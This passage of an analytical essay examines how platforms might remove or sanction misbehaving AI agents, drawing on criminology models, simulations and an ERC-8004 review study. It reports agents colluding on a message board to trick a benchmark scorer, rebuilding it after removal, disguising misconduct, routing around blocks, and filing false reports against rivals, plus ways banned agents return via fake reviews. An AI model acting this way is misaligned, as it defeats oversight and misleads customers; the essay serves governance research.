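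Investigators disagree about the agents' purpose. The benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, and 93% of the discussion on the board concerned those 198. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were apparently looking for the solutions. The evaluation organisation METR found that they most often joined out of curiosity about the scoring program, which they hoped to trick. According to OpenAI, most of them already had correct answers but wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had obtained them. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

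Lemieux and Abouzeid describe some of these events as "displacement-like". The term best fits the rebuilt message board and the edited activity, because agents resumed or disguised misconduct after someone interfered with it. It fits the blocked download less well, because the agent's original route was lawful and there was no existing violation to displace. The block may have prompted a new one. In both kinds of case, the agent still had a reason to look for another route after one was closed.

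This supports Lemieux and Abouzeid's recommendation to check, after adding each new safeguard, where misconduct has moved. They also recommend giving agents an approved way to abandon a task they can't complete. OpenAI now rewards its models for stopping safely. This reduces the gain from finding another route and doesn't require blocking every route in advance.

Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the incidents they collected are not a causal test. The collection includes only misconduct that somebody noticed and disclosed, and there is no matching record of agents that stopped when blocked. Only the AI Security Institute reported how many runs it examined, and its agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122. The institute deliberately gave those agents internet access and switched off some usual safeguards, so that rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

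The incidents are even weaker evidence about fines and other threatened penalties, because the agents encountered obstacles and none is known to have expected a punishment. Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest testing whether obstacles cause this behaviour by comparing blocked tasks with feasible ones under identical safeguards. Threatening a penalty in half of the runs, and recording everything the agents did on every available route, would show whether the penalty reduced harm or only changed the route the agents took.

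## Incapacitation and replacement

Each obstacle in those incidents blocked one route but left the agent running, so it could look for another. Removing the agent blocks all its routes at once, and works even on agents that ignore threats. A purchasing assistant that ignores a fine can't buy anything once the company withdraws its access to the ordering system.

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, a design for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, gives another reason to prefer removal. Since many agents can't remember earlier sanctions, Johnson concludes that the system itself has to enforce a sanction as a restriction on access. (Johnson's design includes graduated sanctions of this kind, but the simulation never triggered them, so they remain untested.)

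The weak point of removal is the fourth premise, that nobody takes over what the removed agent was doing.

### When is removal worth its cost?

Steven Shavell's *A Model of Optimal Incapacitation* (1987) leaves out deterrence. People in the model do harm at some rate whatever the punishment, and the state can prevent it only by locking them up. The best policy is to hold someone for as long as the harm they would do if free exceeds the cost of holding them. The original offence matters only as evidence of the harm the person would do if released.

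Blocking an AI agent requires no cells or guards, so the main loss is the useful work it would have done. Under Shavell's rule, a ban should last as long as the agent would do more harm than good. The ban could be permanent if nobody fixes the agent, but it should end once somebody does.

Shavell (2014), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation*, puts the two effects together. People live for two periods and can commit one crime in each. In the main example, a crime gains the offender 10 and does harm of 100. Each period in prison costs the prisoner 20 and the state 5. What the best sentences can achieve depends on the chance of catching an offender:

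| Chance of capture | Effect of the best sentences |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Deter everyone |
| 20% to 50% | Deter the young, who have two periods to lose, but not the old |
| Below 20% | Deter nobody, but prevent second crimes by the young people caught |

In the last row, imprisoning a young offender for both periods costs 50. It prevents a second crime that would have caused society a net loss of 90, which is the harm of 100 minus the offender's gain of 10. Each capture therefore has a net benefit of 40, whether the state catches 1% of offenders or 19%. If a crime did harm of only 40, preventing it would be worth 30, which is less than the sentence costs.

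A fine whose expected cost is too low to deter anyone only transfers money. Removing an offender still prevents whatever they would have done next, so removal can be useful where detection is too poor for deterrence. But it can't prevent much if captures are rare. With a 5% chance of capture in this example, removal saves an average of 2 per person, compared with a total loss of 180 from that person's two crimes.

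The prospect of removal can also deter, because a prisoner loses the gains from later crimes. In the example, this means a 20% chance of capture is enough to deter the young, instead of 25%. An operator with a profitable account has a similar reason to avoid a ban.

Shavell mentions the economist Isaac Ehrlich's objection that if the police lock up car thieves, new thieves may emerge to meet the demand for stolen cars. The 2014 model does not include such replacements, so its estimate of what removal prevents is an upper limit.

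### What one removal prevents

To allow for replacement, let A be the harm that the removed agent would still have done, r the share of it that others take over, and W the value lost through wrongful removals, averaged over each correct one. The benefit of a removal is then

A × (1 − r) − W.

Suppose a platform removes a sales agent that would have made 50 more misleading claims, each costing a customer 40, so A is 2,000. The platform also removes one honest agent by mistake for every four dishonest ones. If an honest agent's future work is worth 600 to its customers and operator, W is 150.

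| Share taken over (r) | Harm prevented | Loss from wrongful removals | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 150 | 1,850 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 150 | −150 |

The removal does more harm than good once others take over more than 92.5% of the claims. If others take over all of them, removal prevents no claims, so no benefit offsets the harm from wrongful removals.

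Timing also matters, because A includes only future harm. If the platform doesn't act until the agent has made 45 of its 50 claims, A is 200. If others take over half of the remaining claims, removing the agent prevents harm of 100, which is less than the losses from mistakes. Late removal is a serious problem with software that can do most of its damage before a person looks at the first complaint.

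A noisy test makes W larger. For example, SWARM's strictest freeze threshold apparently caught honest agents too. And r can be above 100% if the successor is worse than the agent it replaces, which can happen when an operator switches to a model with fewer safeguards.

### Prisons, pardons and drug markets

Prison sentences can reduce crime through deterrence or through incapacitation, which means keeping offenders locked up, so either effect could explain a fall in crime after a tougher law. In 1999, Daniel Kessler and Steven Levitt tried to separate the two by studying Proposition 8, which California's voters passed in 1982. It lengthened sentences for repeat offenders who committed certain serious crimes. These offenders would have gone to prison anyway, so the law could add to incapacitation only once their old sentences would have ended. Any fall in crime before then had to come from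 deterrence.

Kessler and Levitt estimated that the law reduced the crimes it covered by 4% after one year and 8% after three. But in 2006 Cheryl Webster, Anthony Doob and Franklin Zimring pointed out that the analysis had used data from only every other year. When they added the missing years, they found that crime had started to fall before the law passed. Levitt disputed their criticism, but the result looks too fragile to settle how much of prison's effect is deterrence.

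Italy's 2006 pardon provides better evidence on incapacitation. That August, the country released about 22,000 people, more than a third of its prisoners, without reducing penalties for anyone else. Paolo Buonanno and Steven Raphael found that crime rose immediately. They estimated that each year a person spent in prison had been preventing well over a dozen reported crimes, mostly thefts.

The pardon may understate the effect of removal, because released prisoners faced the threat of serving the rest of their old sentence, on top of any new one, if they committed another sufficiently serious crime within five years. The rise in crime also suggests that other thieves had not fully replaced the prisoners, but it doesn't prove this, since replacements could have kept stealing alongside those released.

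Ben Vollaard studied a change in the opposite direction, a Dutch law of 2001 that let courts imprison prolific offenders for about two years instead of about two months. Many of these offenders were drug addicts with more than ten convictions. Vollaard found large falls in theft, but each additional long sentence prevented much less theft as cities applied the law to more people. This fits the formula, because A is largest for the few people who offend most.

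Drug dealing is the standard example of replacement, since a dealer's customers still want drugs after the arrest. The number of Americans in prison for drug offences rose about fifteenfold between 1980 and 2000. Ilyana Kuziemko and Levitt estimated that tougher punishment since 1985 had raised the price of cocaine by only 5% to 15%, so imprisoning dealers can't have reduced supply much. However, imprisoning drug offenders reduced violent and property crime almost as much as imprisoning other offenders did, so locking up a dealer can prevent other crimes even if someone else takes over the drug sales.

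An AI agent that posts fake reviews for a paying client is like the dealer, because the client will still want fake reviews after the agent is banned. If an agent does harm because of a fault nobody wanted, there is no such demand, so removing the agent can work well as long as its successor doesn't have the same fault.

### What has to be removed

Removing an AI agent could mean stopping a process, closing an account, withdrawing a model or excluding a company, whereas removing a burglar means removing one person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent instance" for a model set up for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. It points out that two instances of the same model can behave differently and may deserve different treatment.

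| Target of the removal | Possible replacements | Others who lose |
|---|---|---|
| A running copy | Another copy with the same instructions | Hardly anyone |
| An account | The same agent with a new account | Anyone who shares the account |
| A model version | A rival's model, or a slightly altered copy | Every operator that uses the version |
| An operator | A new company with the same owner, or a competitor | The operator's honest customers and staff |

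Removal prevents harm only if it eliminates the cause. If an operator has told its agents to close every sale by any means, stopping one copy achieves nothing, because the next copy will receive the same instructions. If the model has a fault that appears with any operator, closing one operator's account leaves the fault in place for all the others. Stopping one copy is enough when the problem comes from something that happened to that copy, such as reading a malicious web page. OpenAI's attempt to clear its agents' message board failed because other agents still had a use for the board and rebuilt it within days.

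The ability to stop an agent depends on who controls the system it runs in. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. A company that runs all the agents in a system can stop any of them. When several companies share a platform with agreed rules, no single company has that control over the whole system. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. Replacement is therefore likely to be the greatest problem where a platform can remove only an account.

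### Letting agents report each other

A platform also has to identify the agents worth removing. Checking every agent is expensive, so it could ask agents to report one another. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated environments:

- In a social media market, agents advertised products to 64 simulated users, who voted for the posts they preferred. The rules came from Meta's advertising policies and banned deceptive claims, among other things.
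- In a chatbot contest, pairs of agents answered the same request and five simulated users chose the better answer. The rules came from OpenAI's policies.
- In a fishery, agents decided how many fish to take from a shared lake. The stock could recover from moderate fishing but would collapse if they took too many. The rules came from a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

Half of the agents in each run were good and half were bad. In the main experiments, all of them used versions of the same Qwen model. Some bad agents had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. Others had hostile instructions, ranging from an order to win at all costs to an explicit order to misuse the reporting system. Runs lasted up to 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt repeated each setting with eight random seeds.

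At first, the rule was to remove any agent as soon as it was reported. The agents with bad training exploited this in the social media and chatbot environments by filing false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. As a result, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports, and the rule removed bad agents faster than good ones.

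Ye and Steinhardt explain the difference by what each agent had to gain. An advertiser benefits when any competitor disappears, honest or not, while a fisher benefits most from the removal of whoever is taking too many fish. But when the bad agents were told to win whatever the consequences, they filed false reports in the fishery too, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

The next test compared this rule with four others in 12 settings, which combined three environments with four kinds of bad agent. The score compares the share of rule-breakers removed with the share of compliant agents removed, and removing agents at random would score 1.

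| Rule | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings in which it came first or second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Check each report with a small model first | 0.92 | 5.07 | 3 |
| Check, and remove the reporter if the report is false | 0.72 | 6.83 | 6 |
| Weight reports by the reporter's reputation | 1.25 | 7.65 | 4 |
| Same, with escalating penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 | 11 |

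Under the last rule, a reporter with v accurate reports and f false ones has a reputation of

(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

Every agent starts with a reputation of two thirds, and k sets the weight of a false report. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the small model checks the target when that score reaches two thirds. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone. With k at 3, an agent with four accurate and four false reports has a reputation of only 0.16, so it would take five reports from such agents to trigger a check. Without the extra weight and the escalation, its reputation would still be 0.55.

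The escalating penalty reduces a false reporter's influence but never removes it. Removing false reporters outright did better in five of the 12 settings, mostly those where bad agents had instructions to abuse the system and lied often enough to be caught. But outright removal also excluded good agents that had made an honest mistake or that the small model had misjudged, and in one setting it did worse than chance. A platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect has good reason to prefer the escalating penalty.

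However, these scores measure who was removed, not how much harm the removals prevented. Suppose an agent misleads one customer in each of 15 rounds, causing harm of 40 each time. Removing it after round 2 prevents harm of 520, while removing it after round 14 prevents only 40, but the scores count each as one rule-breaker removed. An agent also counted as a rule-breaker after a single clear violation, however minor. In the fishery, the number of fish left in the lake would have measured more directly whether removal helped.

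The study also leaves out most forms of replacement. Removed agents could not return, and no new ones joined. In the social media market, though, users continued to vote after a removal, so the remaining agents could win the removed agent's audience. Users who switched to an equally deceptive agent were no better off.

### Cheap pseudonyms

Outside a simulation, an agent that loses its account may be able to open another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem for online communities. If new names are free, a cheat can discard a bad reputation and return under a new name, and nobody can distinguish it from an honest newcomer. Users can protect themselves by distrusting every newcomer until it has earned their trust. Returning cheats then lose business, but so do honest newcomers. If each newcomer loses 30 in business while it builds trust,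 and one newcomer in 20 is a returning cheat, then 19 honest newcomers lose 570 between them so that one cheat loses 30. Friedman and Resnick showed that no arrangement can do much better as long as names are free.

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) analyse when an AI agent would give up a good reputation to steal from its customers. The cost of stealing is the sum of the agent's honest fee for the period, any deposit it loses, the expense of re-entering the market, and the future income its old reputation would have earned. Stealing pays if the amount stolen is greater than this cost.

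If a new identity immediately attracts as much business as the old one, no future income is lost. Without a deposit, the threat of losing a reputation then deters only thefts worth up to the cost of re-entry plus one period's fee. If customers avoid newcomers, the lost income can be much larger than the cost of creating an account.

In the paper's baseline case, an agent handles business worth 100 per period, earns a fee of 6 on it, and could steal 70. Re-entry costs 5, and the new identity attracts business worth only 1, which never grows. The table gives the present value of each choice.

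| Agent | Staying honest | Stealing and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts the future by 5% per period | 120 | 66 |
| Discounts it by 10% | 60 | 66 |
| Discounts it by 10%, with a deposit of 30 | 51 | 35 |

The patient agent stays honest because its reputation is worth more than it could steal. The less patient agent steals, but a deposit of 30 is enough to stop it. If locking up money costs 3% per period, the deposit also costs an honest agent 0.9 out of its fee of 6. Gatta and colleagues also show that larger deposits give honest agents less reason to invest in the quality of their work.

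A better reputation doesn't always make an agent more trustworthy. In the example without a deposit, the less patient agent stays honest while its business is below about 45, so customers see an excellent record. Once the business grows larger, the agent steals, because the amount it could steal grows faster than the value of its future fees.

All of this assumes that the agent, or an operator acting for it, calculates well and cares about future income. The results also cover only when theft is profitable, not how much customers lose. Still, they show that a ban can help deter theft even if the agent can return, because the agent loses its track record. In the model, making an agent start again under a new name generally deters theft better than letting it continue under the old name with a lower rating. But such a ban incapacitates the agent only until it opens a new account.

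### Fake reviewers on ERC-8004

The threat of losing a reputation is weaker still if an agent can buy a new one. ERC-8004 is a public standard for registering AI agents on blockchains and recording feedback about them, with no company in charge. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They found about 173,000 registrations, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and listed a service.

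The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by rating them from a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of wallets under common control by tracing who had first sent money to each reviewer and flagging reviewers whose money came from the same original source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as fake | Share of feedback from them | Rated agents with no other feedback | Median cost of a review |
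|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money is only circumstantial evidence, since one company can fund wallets for many unrelated people, so some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks automated. The percentages for BNB Smart Chain come from only 76 reviewers, about 45 of whom were flagged and supplied nearly all of its feedback.

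For the typical agent, one review with the maximum score was enough to raise its average above 90 out of 100. On Base, such a review costs about a quarter of a cent, while the typical agent for which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments had received $0.70. A banned agent could therefore buy back a good average almost for free, and the threat of lost income that keeps the patient agent honest would largely disappear. This works only if customers trust the raw average. Those who ignore unverified reviews would be harder to fool, but at least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain had no proof of payment or link to a task.

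Fake reviews can also lower a competitor's average score. A platform that automatically removed agents with low scores would have the same problem as the simulation in which any report led to removal, and false reports would be even easier to make.

The study shows that counting identities is a poor way to count independent opinions. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the total influence of each person or funding source, however many wallets they use, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. The study doesn't show how many of the fake reviewers worked for agents that had returned after a ban, or whether anyone lost money.

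### Binding agents to people

Identity binding would make it harder for banned agents to return. Chan and colleagues define it as verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A platform could then ban every account with the same owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only for a legal claim, or confirm that a real person is responsible without naming them.

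In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose checking a model's code, its behaviour over time, its cryptographic keys and a time-limited authorisation from a human owner. They assume that attackers can register valid identities and copy models at negligible cost. The authorisation is therefore the most useful of these checks for enforcing bans, because altering a model changes its fingerprint and new keys are easy to create, but the owner remains the same person.

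People can get around identity binding too. Chan and colleagues warn that some services know their users only by a pseudonym, and that people can strip identifying data from an agent's output. An owner could also pay somebody else to register, or set up another company, as the taxi owner in *Walkovszky* did. Identity binding also doesn't stop a competing operator with a genuine identity from supplying fake reviews to a client who still wants them.

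The main drawback of binding is that it makes mistakes more serious. In the earlier example, a wrongly removed operator lost an account worth 600, so W was 150. If the ban follows the operator to every platform and costs it 6,000, W rises to 1,500. The benefit of a correct removal is then at most 500, and it disappears once others take over a quarter of the harm. A platform that makes its bans hard to escape therefore needs better evidence before imposing one, and a quick appeals process. Verification also creates a store of personal data that somebody could steal, and shuts out people who have good reasons to remain anonymous.

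### Halting a model at its developer

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can stop every copy at once, so no copy is left to take over. But this also stops all the useful work the copies were doing.

The harm prevented by halting a model is hard to measure because nobody can observe what its copies would have done during the halt. Whether the halt reduces harm in the long run depends on what the developer changes before restarting the model, since a model that resumes with the same access and tendencies can do the same harm later.

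Halting a model that many customers use can deprive them of a lot of value. Suppose a version has 10,000 running copies, 10 of which would each do harm of 2,000 a day. The other 9,990 are each worth 5 a day to their users. Halting all of them would prevent harm of 20,000 a day, but users would lose value of 49,950, so it would be better to find and stop the 10. If 100 copies were harmful, a halt would prevent harm of 200,000 a day and users would lose 49,500. A developer-level halt therefore makes most sense when a fault is widespread or the harmful copies can't be found in time.

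Users may also switch to another company's model during a halt. That reduces their losses, but the replacement can cause harm in the halted model's place if it has the same fault or weaker safeguards. If the developer has already published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, a halt can't stop the copies on other people's computers.
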